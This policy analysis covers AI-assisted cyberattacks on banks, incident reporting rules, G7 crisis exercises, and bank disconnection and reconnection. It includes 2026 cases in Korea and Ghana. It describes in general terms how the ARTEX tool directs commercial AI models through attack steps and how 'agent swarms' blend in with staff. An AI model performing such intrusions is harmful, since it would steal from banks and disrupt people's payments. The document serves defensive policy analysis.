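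This was a binding decision about who could use a frontier model, and no financial authority made it. Swift, as a Belgian company, would have lost any access it had. The decision also caused trouble inside US banks, whose security teams employ foreigners and work from offices in several countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised companies to consider whether they needed controls to check the nationality of AI users.

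The suddenness of the ban was itself a problem for defenders. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration among cybersecurity companies and noted that Anthropic had been planning to open the models to more businesses. A bank halfway through checking its payment software with one model cannot easily switch to another overnight. The ban did not last. Payward was using Mythos 5 by 18 August, and Reuters wrote at the end of that month that the US had limited Mythos to its own nationals "at one point". But the episode showed that the US government can withdraw a model without notice from foreign banks that rely on it for their defences.

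Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The order locked out the Bundesbank but would not have stopped an American criminal. It had no effect on models from other countries, and two of the three models that CrowdStrike linked to the Korean attacks came from Chinese companies.

### ARTEX and open-weight models

The Korean attacks also show how little a developer can do once a tool is public. ARTEX, the program whose traces investigators found, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2026. On 7 October, CrowdStrike linked it to the attacks. The next day its Chinese developer, who uses the name Autumn-27, cited misuse of the tool and announced that the code would no longer be public, updated or supported. AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that the GitHub page had disappeared by the time Reuters checked.

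By then at least nine South Korean banks had been targets. Copies already downloaded still work, and attacks on Korean firms continued. Daishin Securities detected an intruder on 17 October, nine days after the developer closed the project, although nobody has said publicly that this intruder used ARTEX. The closure may keep the program away from less determined criminals, and existing copies will go out of date. It also takes a cheap tool away from small firms that wanted to test their own systems for weak points, the use the developer said it was meant for.

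ARTEX is software that connects to AI models from other companies, such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and directs them through the steps of an attack. This gives those companies a second chance to stop the attack. If the attacker reaches a model through a company's servers, the company can notice the pattern, close the account and give the police its records. The attacker can open another account, but has to do so each time one is closed.

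An open-weight model removes that chance because anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see what it is doing or switch it off. DeepSeek and the Chinese company behind GLM, the other Chinese model in CrowdStrike's list, usually publish their models in this form. A financial supervisor has no one to contact who can stop a model running on a thief's own machine, and even a government with full power over the developer can only act before the release.

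Open-weight models do have advantages for defenders. A bank in Dhaka can run one without permission from the US government or an American AI developer, and without sending its code to a foreign company. An order like the one in June could not take the model away. For banks in countries that no developer puts on its early-access list, an open-weight model may be the best defence available, even if it is weaker than the newest closed models.

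### The case for holding models back

Release controls are meant to give defenders time. The ESRB expects frontier models to help defenders eventually, but thinks attackers will gain more in the short to medium term, because banks have to test changes and keep services running while they make repairs. If so, a few months in which only defenders have the strongest model could prevent considerable damage. Weak evidence suggests that the first months went well. Martin wrote on 1 September that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more security updates, but that nobody had yet seen attackers widely exploit the newly disclosed flaws.

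The ESRB considers it likely that criminals will eventually get comparable models through leaks, theft, open release or their own development. Delaying their access therefore helps only to the extent that firms repair their systems in the meantime. Korean inspectors found in October that some firms had not installed updates that were already available.

Early access can also increase the risk to the firms that are slowest to fix flaws. When a software maker publishes an update, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and AI makes this quicker. A large New York bank that has used the model itself may install the update the same day, but a small bank in a poorer country may take months, during which the flaw is no longer secret. This is a serious objection to giving only a few firms early access, though it applies less if the same programme helps slower banks install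 the updates.

Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, has called for AI governance modelled on the Cold War's non-proliferation agreements, according to The Next Web. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a useful model in one respect, because it promised help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. A similar bargain could offer access to AI models for defence to countries that agreed to restrict dangerous ones. But an AI agreement would be harder to police, because uranium is scarce and enrichment plants are hard to hide, while anyone with access to a model's parameters can copy them onto a few disks.

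It would make sense to give the strongest models first to organisations that protect many others, such as Swift, central banks and the suppliers through which small banks connect. Giving them to all 11,500 institutions on Swift would hardly be a control, since any one of them could leak its access or lose it to an intruder. A central bank could check the payment software of every small bank in its country, which would also spread the cost. The ESRB points out that much of the cost of defence is the same for a small bank as for a large one.

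Central banks could do this through an agreement with one AI company, without new powers over the industry, and Bailey's request for a briefing shows that they can at least get AI companies to listen. The main danger is that whoever does the checking would hold a list of every bank's unrepaired flaws, making it an even better target for attackers than South Korea's Financial Security Institute was in November.

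## Who would be told of a cross-border attack, and how fast?

A bank that finds false payment orders can warn the banks that received them, its supervisor, Swift, the police, and other banks that the same thieves may be attacking. The warning to the receiving banks is the most urgent, because only they can still stop the money. The other warnings limit how many more banks the thieves rob, which matters more if thieves can attack dozens of firms in five weeks, as they did in South Korea. The law deals mostly with the report to the supervisor, and each country has its own rules for it.

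### When the clock starts

Every reporting rule needs a trigger, a deadline and a list of facts to report. The FSB (2023) found that national rules had come to differ meaningfully on these points over the previous decade. It had warned in 2021 that this fragmentation could undermine a firm's response to an attack, according to Finextra's *FSB calls for greater convergence in cyber incident reporting*. A bank with offices in several countries has to prepare several different reports, and the people who know most about the attack are usually also the ones trying to stop it.

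The trigger can matter more than the deadline. US regulators' draft of the 36-hour rule started the clock once a bank "believes in good faith" that an incident has occurred, according to *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of three federal bank regulators. The final rule, *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers*, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, starts the clock when the bank "determines" that a reportable incident has occurred. A bank may believe on Friday that an incident has occurred but not determine this until Monday, after its lawyers and investigators have met.

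*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the EU's deadlines under DORA. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its new expectations in *SS1/26* (2026).

| Rule | Clock starts | First report due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: DORA | When the bank classes the incident as major | Within 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 hours after the bank became aware | In force |
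| UK: general duty to notify | When the bank has news its supervisor would reasonably expect | No fixed number of hours | In force |
| UK: new incident rules | When the bank determines that the incident meets a threshold | Within 24 hours | Start on 18 March 2027 |
| US: bank regulators' rule | When the bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred | Within 36 hours | In force |
| US: CIRCIA, for critical infrastructure | When the firm reasonably believes that a substantial incident has occurred | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | Not final |

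The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require cyber incident reports to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In July, CISA expected to finish the rule implementing the act by September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026), but the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told Federal News Network that officials had paid a lot of attention to fitting it in with existing requirements (*White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

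A theft can also fall outside these rules. The US rule covers incidents that materially disrupt, or are likely to disrupt, a bank's operations or services. False orders leave the bank's systems working, so a bank could lose a large sum without a reportable disruption. The new UK definition has a similar gap, because it covers incidents that interrupt a service to outside customers or affect their data. Britain's general duty to notify would probably still apply, and few banks anywhere would hide a nine-figure loss from their supervisor for long. But a bank might not report a $1 million theft to its supervisor within any deadline. The EU's criteria are broader and include malicious access to a bank's systems as well as the bank's losses.

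Failed attacks are even harder to learn about. The PRA excludes near misses from its reporting rules, and in the EU a bank that spots a serious threat may report it but does not have to. If the intruders found inside a Philippine bank's network in 2015 had taken no customer data, the new UK rules would not have required a report, even though one could have given people in Dhaka a very useful warning.

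### A common form

The FSB's 16 recommendations from 2023 were meant to reduce these differences. They advise authorities to accept reports in stages, so that a bank can send a few facts early and the causes later. They also advise authorities to choose triggers and deadlines that do not overload a bank during an attack, remove legal obstacles to sharing reports across borders, and protect what banks send them. Authorities can adopt the recommendations "as appropriate and relevant" (FSB, 2023). The FSB also added reporting terms to its shared glossary, the Cyber Lexicon, and proposed a common form for reports.

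That form became the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), which the FSB published in April 2025. The FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) defines 87 items in four groups:

| Group | What the bank fills in |
|---|---|
| Reporting details | Who is reporting, to which authorities, and whom to contact by phone and email |
| Incident details | What happened, how the bank discovered it and which rule triggered the report |
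| Impact assessment | How severe it is, and which customers, services, transactions and countries it affects |
| Incident closure | The cause, the lessons and the repairs |

Authorities can leave out 39 of the items. The other 48 become compulsory in stages, and 19 are required in the first report and 33 in the next, according to an unofficial guide, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange*.

The items about recipients would help most in a cross-border attack. A bank can address one report to several authorities, and each of them sees who else has received it. An authority can also forward the report to another that the bank has not told, if the two authorities have an information-sharing agreement, and should then tell the bank. The FSB also published a machine-readable version, so an authority's software could search reports from many banks for the same malicious file.

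FIRE does not set a trigger or a deadline, so it would not make any report arrive sooner, and the FSB does not collect the reports. The first version covers only reports that a bank or other firm initiates. The FSB also identified reports in which an authority asks many firms how a sector-wide incident has affected them, but it has not yet designed a form for these. Korean regulators needed this kind of report in October, when they were trying to count the victims.

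Britain is the clearest adopter of FIRE so far. The PRA changed its form to reflect the final version of FIRE, according to the PRA's *PS7/26* (2026), and will share it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, and the Bank of England. Banks start using it in March 2027. Before the reform, many firms were unclear about what to report and when, according to a law firm's note, *Operational incident and third party reporting incidents*. The EU settled the contents of its own reports in October 2024, six months before FIRE was final, so the two forms overlap but differ. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification* (2021), a US bank can simply email or phone the OCC. The FSB suggests that even where no authority has adopted FIRE, a bank could fill it in once and translate the answers into each country's form. The FSB will hold a workshop in 2027 to review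 how FIRE has worked.

### Friday, 7 pm in Frankfurt

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt has branches in London and New York. At 7 pm on a Friday in December, staff discover that false payment orders have gone out from all three offices. It is 6 pm in London, 1 pm in New York and midnight in Dhaka, where the same intruders are inside the Frankfurt bank's correspondent bank. Nobody in Dhaka has noticed, and Bangladesh is not a member of the FSB.

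The table assumes that the Frankfurt bank understands at once how serious the attack is, that all the rules cover it, and that each office reports at its deadline. It uses the UK rules that start in March. The New York branch has a federal licence, so it reports to the OCC, whose rule covers such branches according to eCFR's *Authority, purpose, and scope*.

| Hours since discovery | Time in Frankfurt | Who must have a report by now | Who may still know nothing |
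|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Friday, 11 pm | The German supervisor | Authorities in London, Washington and Dhaka |
| 24 | Saturday, 7 pm | The PRA and the FCA as well | Authorities in Washington and Dhaka |
| 36 | Sunday, 7 am | The OCC as well | Authorities in Dhaka |
| 72 | Monday, 7 pm | CISA as well, if CIRCIA were in force | Authorities in Dhaka |

The London branch may have less time to report than the table shows. According to TLT's *FCA and PRA publish final rules on operational incident reporting*, payment service providers in Britain, which can include banks, will have four hours from detection.

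The bank's first report to the German supervisor would contain the time of discovery, a description, how staff found the false orders and a list of the EU member states affected. It need not mention Bangladesh. The second report, due 72 hours later at 11 pm on Monday, is the first that must describe the thieves' techniques and provide any indicators of compromise, which are traces such as file names and internet addresses that help other banks search for the same intruder. Fast attackers could do a lot of damage before that report arrives.

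The weekend would cause less delay than it did in February 2016, when emails from Dhaka sat unread in New York. EU rules let some financial firms wait until noon on the next working day to report, but banks must meet their deadline even on a Saturday night. However, the deadline applies to the bank and does not ensure that anyone at the supervisor reads the report before Monday.

If staff spent a day treating the orders as a software fault, the US deadline would move to 7 am on Monday in Frankfurt, 36 hours after the bank recognised the theft. The EU requires a first report within 24 hours of the bank becoming aware of the incident, but a bank that classes the incident as major only later has four hours from that decision. A bank that took three days to decide could send its first report 76 hours after discovery and still meet the deadline.

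In practice the supervisors would probably phone one another sooner, since the main ones already work together. The Dhaka bank depends on a warning from the Frankfurt bank, which has good reason to call because it wants its payments stopped. A Swift message might not be enough, because intruders who control the Dhaka bank's terminal can hide it. Staff in Dhaka return to work on Sunday morning, about 34 hours after the discovery, and none of these rules requires anyone to have warned them by then.

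### Swift and FS-ISAC

Swift could warn the Dhaka bank faster than any supervisor, because both banks are its customers. After the 2016 thefts it set up a service that shares technical details of attacks with its customers without naming the victims. It also expects customers to report suspected attacks promptly. If the Frankfurt bank did so on Friday evening, Swift could send the traces to Dhaka the same night, days before the EU's second report was due. The service depends on victims reporting attacks, which Banco del Austro did not do in 2015, and on somebody in Dhaka reading the bulletin at the weekend.

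The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is a non-profit organisation that US financial firms set up in 1999 and that now has members in dozens of countries. Members share malicious files, suspicious addresses and descriptions of attacks, anonymously if they prefer, and mark how widely recipients may pass them on. A bank can share a suspicion without first confirming it. But members pay fees, and a small bank in a poor country is less likely to belong than a large one in New York.

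Companies also need legal protection to share information with each other, because they may fear lawsuits over what they pass on. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides some protection, but it lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025. In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress to renew it for ten years, arguing that AI had made renewal urgent (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

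Suppliers should be another source of warnings. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Bank service provider notification* (2021), a US bank's supplier must tell its bank customers as soon as possible about an incident that disrupts its services for four hours or more. That covers an outage, but a theft like the one through C&M Software in Brazil might not disrupt services, so the supplier might not have to report it under this rule.

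### Reasons to stay quiet

Banks are more willing to share information in confidence than in public. In June, US bank groups asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to drop its rule on disclosing breaches, while asking Congress to keep the confidential sharing law (Pape, 2026, *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*). The disclosure rule normally gives a listed company four business days to announce an incident after deciding that it is material. Banks want to avoid bad publicity, but they also reasonably argue that an early announcement can tell intruders they have been found. Without a disclosure rule, though, the public may learn of a theft only when a newspaper finds out.

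Bankers also fear that news of an attack will start a run on deposits. A confidential report to a supervisor should not cause one, and the PRA treats a possible loss of confidence as a reason to report. But managers may still worry that the report will leak, especially if several governments receive it.

Some of that worry is about the regulators' own security. An incident report can describe flaws that a bank has not yet repaired, which gives hackers a reason to attack regulators too. US bank regulators have promised to tell banks within 72 hours if a breach at the regulator exposes their data. The memo containing this promise is unenforceable, according to Pape (2026), *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*.

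The authorities may also ask for silence, as Philippine officials reportedly did in 2016, so that suspects do not flee or move the money. Supervisors have confidentiality duties too, so FIRE's forwarding feature depends on agreements between authorities. Bangladesh Bank could start accepting reports in FIRE's format without joining the FSB, but it would still need such an agreement with the German supervisor, and it would be too late to negotiate one during an attack.

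### AI developers

The developer of an AI model may be the first to see an attack if the thieves use the model through the company's servers. No EU, UK or US law appears to require the company to warn a central bank. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A bank theft might not count as a serious incident, and an attack that the developer noticed before it caused harm probably would not. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It mainly covers deaths, serious injuries and losses above $1 billion, so even a theft as large as the one from Bangladesh Bank could fall below its threshold.

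The bank reporting rules do not fill this gap, because they apply to banks and their suppliers. CIRCIA might cover some AI companies once its reporting rule is final, but it deals with attacks on a company's own systems, not a customer's misuse of its model against a bank. A developer can still call the bank or the police voluntarily, and the FSB left room for firms outside finance to use FIRE. The developer would first need to work out which bank the attacker was targeting and whether privacy law allowed it to share a customer's data.

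## What have the G7 countries rehearsed, and what could they decide in a crisis?

Once several authorities know about an attack, they may have only hours to agree on a response. They could cut a bank off from a payment system, stop the whole system for a night, or keep everything running and accept the risk of more false payment orders. The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which advises finance ministers and central bank governors, has prepared for such decisions with written guidance and joint exercises. Its members include EU institutions. The US Treasury and the Bank of England chair it, according to the Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Publishes Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response*.

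Most of the guidance belongs to a series called the Fundamental Elements, which began in 2016. These are short lists of good practice on subjects such as ransomware, and the UK government collects them online in *G7 Cyber Expert Group* (2025). The G7 described the first list as non-binding and left each bank or authority to adapt it. Governments can easily agree on non-binding texts because they give nothing up, but nobody can then hold them to what they agreed.

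In September 2025 the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) warned in a statement on AI and cybersecurity that AI could write personalised phishing emails, search software for flaws faster and produce malware that changes to avoid detection. It also listed uses for defenders, such as spotting odd network traffic and deciding which flaws to repair first. It asked banks to consider whether their incident plans covered AI-enhanced attacks, and authorities to build expertise and talk to technology companies. Seven months later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The statement had been right about where AI was heading, but it gave central banks no advice on what to do once such a model arrived.

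### A plan for acting together

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's most relevant text for a crisis is *G7 Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response and Recovery* (2025), which the U.S. Treasury released on 3 December 2025. Its ten elements, grouped into three stages, describe how authorities, banks and their main suppliers can set up a standing arrangement for responding together to cyber incidents.

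The members first agree on the arrangement's purpose, who belongs to it and how they will make decisions. They write a protocol with triggers for activating the arrangement, escalating and standing down, and work out how it connects to other crisis groups. In the second stage they prepare their tools, including ways to disconnect a firm, reconnect it and restore its data. They also settle who will speak to the public and how members will reach one another if the usual networks fail. In the last stage they maintain the arrangement through exercises, regular updates, shared intelligence and enough meetings in person for members to trust each other.

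The text also recommends keeping an up-to-date list of contacts. The advice on backup channels is sensible because the authorities are targets too. Tronco reports that a possible cyberattack led the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network to take some services offline in autumn 2026.

The G7 elements don't set numerical triggers, so each arrangement has to choose its own. One trigger might be that two large banks in different countries have been unable to send payments for three hours. The elements also don't say how many members an arrangement should have. A large group is less likely to leave out someone important, but a small one decides faster and is less likely to leak information. The G7 says the elements are not regulatory expectations, so a supervisor cannot fault a bank, or another authority, for ignoring them.

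The European Union has a comparable arrangement with a firmer legal basis. The ESRB called for it in December 2021 in a formal recommendation, which binds authorities more than a warning does. The EU's three supervisory authorities, for banks, insurers and markets, announced in July 2024 that they would set up the systemic cyber incident coordination framework (EU-SCICF) under DORA. They planned a permanent secretariat, a forum to test the framework and a crisis group to coordinate authorities during an incident, but warned that further development depended on resources.

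The EU framework gives nobody new powers over banks. Its advantage is that it covers Belgium, whose central bank oversees Swift, and Malta, where thieves robbed a bank in 2019. Neither country has its own seat in the G7. But the framework does not include the Federal Reserve or the Bank of Japan. In an attack on Swift's core, the G7 and the EU group would have to work together, and the ECB is the most obvious link because it takes part in both.

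### Three exercises and a fourth

The G7 has announced three exercises for a cross-border attack since 2019, and in October 2026 it decided to rehearse AI-driven attacks as well.

| Date | Scenario | Participants | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Malware in a technical component that many financial firms use | 24 financial authorities and some private firms, led by the Banque de France | Scenario and aims |
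| April 2024 | A large cyberattack on financial firms and infrastructure | Finance ministries, central banks, supervisors and market authorities, with some private firms | Scenario and aims |
| 18 May 2026 | A large cyberattack across all G7 countries | Finance ministries, central banks, supervisors and market authorities | Scenario, aims and a promise of more exercises |
| Not set by mid-October 2026 | AI-driven attacks on the financial system | G7 financial authorities, possibly with private firms | The decision to hold it |

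The 2024 exercise was meant to improve how the authorities coordinate and communicate. In a May 2026 exercise, they tested improvements from earlier simulations and workshops on response, recovery and crisis communication, according to the Bank of Canada (2026). The statement calls the exercise a success but does not name the improvements or say whether they worked, how long the authorities took to reach one another, or whether the authorities agreed on any joint action.

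Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of the authorities that responded slowly would help an attacker. But the group could publish how long it took to get every member onto one call without naming the last to join. The ECB went further in 2021, when it published an independent review of the previous year's failures in TARGET2, even though that system was as sensitive as anything the G7 rehearses. One of those failures had stopped TARGET2 for almost 11 hours.

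Nearly five years passed between the first and second exercises, and two between the second and third. The group has adopted a long-term strategy to hold them more often. The G7's agreed guidance, *G-7 Fundamental Elements of Cyber Exercise Programmes* (2020), already advised public and private bodies to rehearse their response plans regularly. In its version of the May statement, the U.S. Treasury (2026) promised to deepen practical cooperation through the group when the United States takes over the G7 presidency.

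The AI exercises came out of a meeting of G7 finance ministers and central bank governors in Bangkok on 15 October. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the ministers had approved the idea after their deputies discussed it, according to *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article that relays Reuters' reporting. In these tabletop exercises, officials will talk through a scenario without touching live systems. A Japanese finance ministry official told Reuters that the authorities would use the results to check their procedures and revise their crisis manuals. Two days after the meeting there was no date for the exercises, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

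An AI scenario should probably differ from earlier ones mainly by moving faster. Colliander cites an IMF finding that in over 70% of cases in 2026, software makers barely had time to repair a flaw before somebody exploited it, 20 percentage points more than in 2025. A useful exercise would therefore start with no repair available and banks in several countries already affected. Officials would have to decide what to switch off before they knew the cause.

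Who takes part will also matter. The May statement mentions only financial authorities, not Swift, the police or any AI developer, although a developer may be the only one able to close the account an attacker is using. Foreign ministries hold their own discussions, and in November they promised to cooperate over North Korea's cyberattacks (*G7 Foreign Chiefs Vow to Cooperate over N. Korea's Cyberattacks* (2026)).

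### Who could cut off a bank?

In the Frankfurt bank example, false orders go out from the bank's offices in Frankfurt, London and New York on a Friday evening. Several bodies could cut it off, each in a different way.

| Who decides | What they can stop | Source of the power | Who lets the bank back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another bank | Its own dealings with the Frankfurt bank | Its contract and its own judgement | The same bank |
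| Swift | The Frankfurt bank's use of Swift | Swift's terms for customers | Swift |
| A payment system's operator | The bank's access to that system | The system's rules | The operator |
| A supervisor | The activities of a bank it supervises | Banking law | The supervisor |
| A government | All banks in its country, or dealings with a sanctioned bank | Emergency or sanctions law | The government |

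The other banks can act fastest, and the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* (31 July 2026) explains how. A bank's security staff may cut the connection in an emergency, but the managers responsible for the business decide whether to restore it. The bank can also take a milder step, such as stopping payments in either direction while the connection stays up, blocking the other side's access to particular systems, or switching off the systems that exchange data.

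The milder steps deserve more attention. If a correspondent bank refuses to pay the Frankfurt bank's orders but still exchanges messages with it, warnings and recalls can get through. Bangladesh Bank lost both at once in 2016. But the intruders may be reading the messages too, so the two banks also need to speak by phone.

Swift can suspend a customer under its own terms, but the best-known removals followed political decisions. In March 2022, EU governments barred seven Russian banks from Swift with ten days' notice. Sanctions are poorly suited to cutting off a hacked bank, because all 27 governments must agree to impose them and again to lift them, and because they punish a victim. Removing the bank from Swift would not necessarily isolate it either, if it also sends orders through another network.

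Payment system operators generally have rules that let them suspend participants. Under T2's rules, for example, a euro-area central bank can suspend a participant that threatens the system's safety. The Federal Reserve similarly controls access to Fedwire. Suspension from a settlement system is more drastic than one correspondent bank's refusal to handle a bank's payments, because it can stop the suspended bank from paying anyone in that currency and leave the banks awaiting its payments short of money.

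The Frankfurt bank's home supervisor could order all three offices to stop, since the branches belong to the same company. British and American authorities could act only against the branch in their own country. If the problem were in Swift's core, only the National Bank of Belgium could order a suspension, and only after it had designated Swift under the new law.

Finance ministries' most drastic option is a bank holiday, when a government closes every bank for a time. The G7's elements mention it as an action that authorities could prepare in advance. Greece closed its banks for three weeks in 2015 to stop a run. A holiday would give banks time to search their systems, but banks in other countries would stay open and be left waiting for payments from the closed ones. It could also delay warnings, as a public holiday in Manila did during the 2016 Bangladesh Bank theft.

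A G7 decision to cut off a bank or close a system would therefore consist of several national decisions made at the same time. The Cyber Expert Group can bring the right people together and suggest a common response, but it cannot order one. If the Federal Reserve suspended the Frankfurt bank from Fedwire while the ECB kept it in T2, the bank could still make payments in euros but not in dollars. Both authorities might intend that result, or it might be a mistake that neither notices until Monday.

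### Letting it back

Reconnecting a bank is harder than disconnecting it because someone has to declare it safe. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice* (2025) sets out five phases, drawn largely from industry guidance. One of its models came from SIFMA, a US trade association for securities firms. According to SIFMA's *Reconnection Framework* (2025), a British industry group had based its own version on SIFMA's text.

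The Frankfurt bank would first assess how the intruders got in and what they reached. It would then remediate by removing them and rebuilding its systems to a state it can show to be clean. In the third phase, it would assure the others, normally with an attestation. This is a statement signed by a senior person responsible for security or operations, ideally backed by an outside security company. Reconnection would start with a few partners and low-value test payments, first on test systems and then outside working hours. If those went well, traffic would increase under close monitoring until the bank had fully recovered. The phases may overlap. The 2026 annex adds disconnection as phase 0, before assessment.

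Each partner bank decides for itself when it has enough information. Many will want to talk to the Frankfurt bank directly, because industry-wide calls give them only a starting point. If 200 banks each wanted half an hour, the calls would take 100 hours of the security team's time while it was still repairing systems. The G7 Cyber Expert Group notes in the annex that partners usually have to decide before they receive the forensic report, which explains the attack in detail.

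The bigger difficulty is that no bank wants to be the first to reconnect to a repaired bank, because the first takes the risk alone while the others learn from its experience. Each bank's caution is reasonable, but together they could keep the repaired bank out of the market for days, long enough for it to run out of money. A central bank could break the deadlock by readmitting the bank to its own settlement system and lending to it in the meantime. The G7's framework does not give central banks that role, perhaps because a central bank that vouched for a bank would share the blame if the intruders were still there.

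AI makes an attestation less valuable. The statement mostly covers the route the intruders took, and the partner banks infer that this route is now closed. If an attacker's AI can find another unrepaired flaw within days, the partners also need to know how quickly the Frankfurt bank would notice a second intrusion. The framework calls for assurance of continued monitoring, and partners might do well to give that more weight than the account of the first break-in.

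Some payment operators have made parts of this process compulsory. The Options Clearing Corporation, which stands between buyers and sellers of US stock options, requires members that have had a security incident to provide a reconnection attestation and a checklist. Fedwire, T2 and Swift could add a similar requirement to their rules, and one accepted attestation could then replace many separate ones.

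### When payments stop

Most of these decisions become easier if customers have another way to pay, but they seldom do. The OMFIF think tank's Digital Monetary Institute and the German company Giesecke+Devrient surveyed 25 central banks and published the results on 1 December 2026. According to Tronco, over 70% of the banks considered a 24-hour outage at their country's main payment provider a serious danger to financial stability. But in 23 of the 25 countries, people could not pay offline at all or could do so only through limited or proprietary schemes.

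Giesecke+Devrient prints banknotes and sells technology for offline payments, so it has an interest in the finding. The sample of 25 central banks is also small. But in 2024, Federal Reserve staff similarly found no evidence of a fully offline digital payment system in live use. Systems sold as offline typically record the payment without a connection and need one later to settle it. Until then, a buyer could spend the same money twice, and someone would have to bear the loss. In the survey, 71% of central banks named offline payments among the issues that most needed public intervention.

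Cash is the remaining fallback for shoppers. A ransomware attack in February 2026 on BridgePay, a US payment processor, led some merchants and local governments to accept only cash. A shop can manage that way for a few days, but a company that pays 5,000 salaries by bank transfer can't, and neither can a bank that owes another bank $100 million by the evening.

If the usual payment systems fail, banks have to send fewer payments by slower means. The euro area's central banks keep a separate contingency system for the most critical payments in case T2 fails. If Swift failed, banks could confirm orders by phone and secure email, but only a few. For example, if a bank normally sends 10,000 orders a day and confirming each one takes five minutes, it would need more than 100 clerks working eight hours each. The bank would have to choose which payments go first, and its correspondent banks abroad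 would have to agree with the choice, since a payment that one bank treats as urgent can be left waiting at another.

Regulators have begun to plan for longer outages. On 15 October Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told banks that they could no longer assume their defences would hold against AI-driven attacks, according to Colliander. The Bank is working with them on how to rebuild their systems from scratch, which might take far longer than the 24 hours in the survey question.

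### Ghana, 27 November 2026

Ghana had to use its fallback six weeks after the Bangkok meeting. On Friday 27 November, customers of several banks could not open their banking apps or transfer money. Four banks blamed system maintenance and a fifth reported technical difficulties, according to *Ghanaian banks face service outages amid cyberattack investigations* (2026) in The New Statesman, an Accra newspaper. On Sunday the country's Cyber Security Authority confirmed that a series of attacks had caused the outages (The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks cause widespread digital banking outages in Ghana* (2026)). The Bank of Ghana confirmed this the same day in a press release, *Recent Cyber Attacks and Service Disruptions*, and the news reached neighbouring countries through reports such as Vanguard's *Banks in Ghana hit by cyberattacks* (2026).

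The attacks in Ghana disrupted instant transfers between banks and transfers between bank accounts and mobile money wallets, which let people keep and send money by phone. These channels carry about 91 billion cedis ($7.7 billion) a month, or about $250 million a day, and parts of them were still offline on Wednesday 2 December, according to The New Statesman's *Cyberattacks disrupt Ghana digital payment systems and bank transfers* (2026). The average payment this year was about 1,750 cedis ($150), so the outage hit households and small businesses, and it came at the end of the month, when many people are paid.

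The Bank of Ghana lowered the daily limits on bank accounts and wallets, and for the first time set limits for the agents who exchange cash for mobile money. Customers who needed more had to prove their identity at a branch (Graphic Online's *Bank of Ghana confirms cyberattack on banks; temporarily limits daily digital withdrawals*). The Bank also extended banking hours and said that deposits were safe (Graphic Online's *Deposits not compromised*). It was working with the banks, the cyber authority and GhIPSS, the company that runs the transfer systems, to contain the attacks and restore services (allAfrica's *Ghana*, 2026).

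The limits cap what a thief can take from each account and slow a run on deposits. Branches gave people a slow fallback. Communication went less well. For two days the banks told customers that the problem was maintenance. The G7's elements recommend agreeing on such messages beforehand, which is sensible because a bank that has just corrected its story will find it harder to convince people that their deposits are safe.

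According to GhanaWeb's *BoG uncovers 'sophisticated' cyber-attack behind banking disruptions* (2026), the Bank of Ghana identified the cause as an "agent swarm", several AI agents that divide an intrusion among themselves and share what they find. Such agents can use valid passwords and ordinary administrative tools, so they are hard to tell from staff. If the Bank is right, AI agents have already helped to stop a country's everyday payments, which did not happen in South Korea. But GhanaWeb's details are about how swarms work in general. The evidence from Korea is stronger, because investigators there found traces of a particular program and CrowdStrike named the models. It is also unclear how much of Ghana's outage the attackers caused directly and how much came from banks switching off services to contain them.

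The attack's effects were domestic, but it also involved foreign companies. Access Bank belongs to a Nigerian group and Stanbic to a South African one, so both parent companies presumably had to decide whether to keep their own systems connected to Accra.

### Who is missing

Ghana is not a member of the G7, and neither are most of the countries whose banks lost money through Swift. All six banks in the US indictment were outside the G7, and only the Maltese one was in the EU. India, where thieves robbed Cosmos Bank in 2018, is not a member either, nor is China, which is home to the CIPS network and several leading AI developers.

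One argument for keeping the group small is that members who rehearse together reveal which of their systems are weak and how long they take to react. G7 governments would not share this information with China while they accuse Chinese groups of hacking them, and China would presumably be just as unwilling. In a larger group, members might not admit to problems during an exercise.

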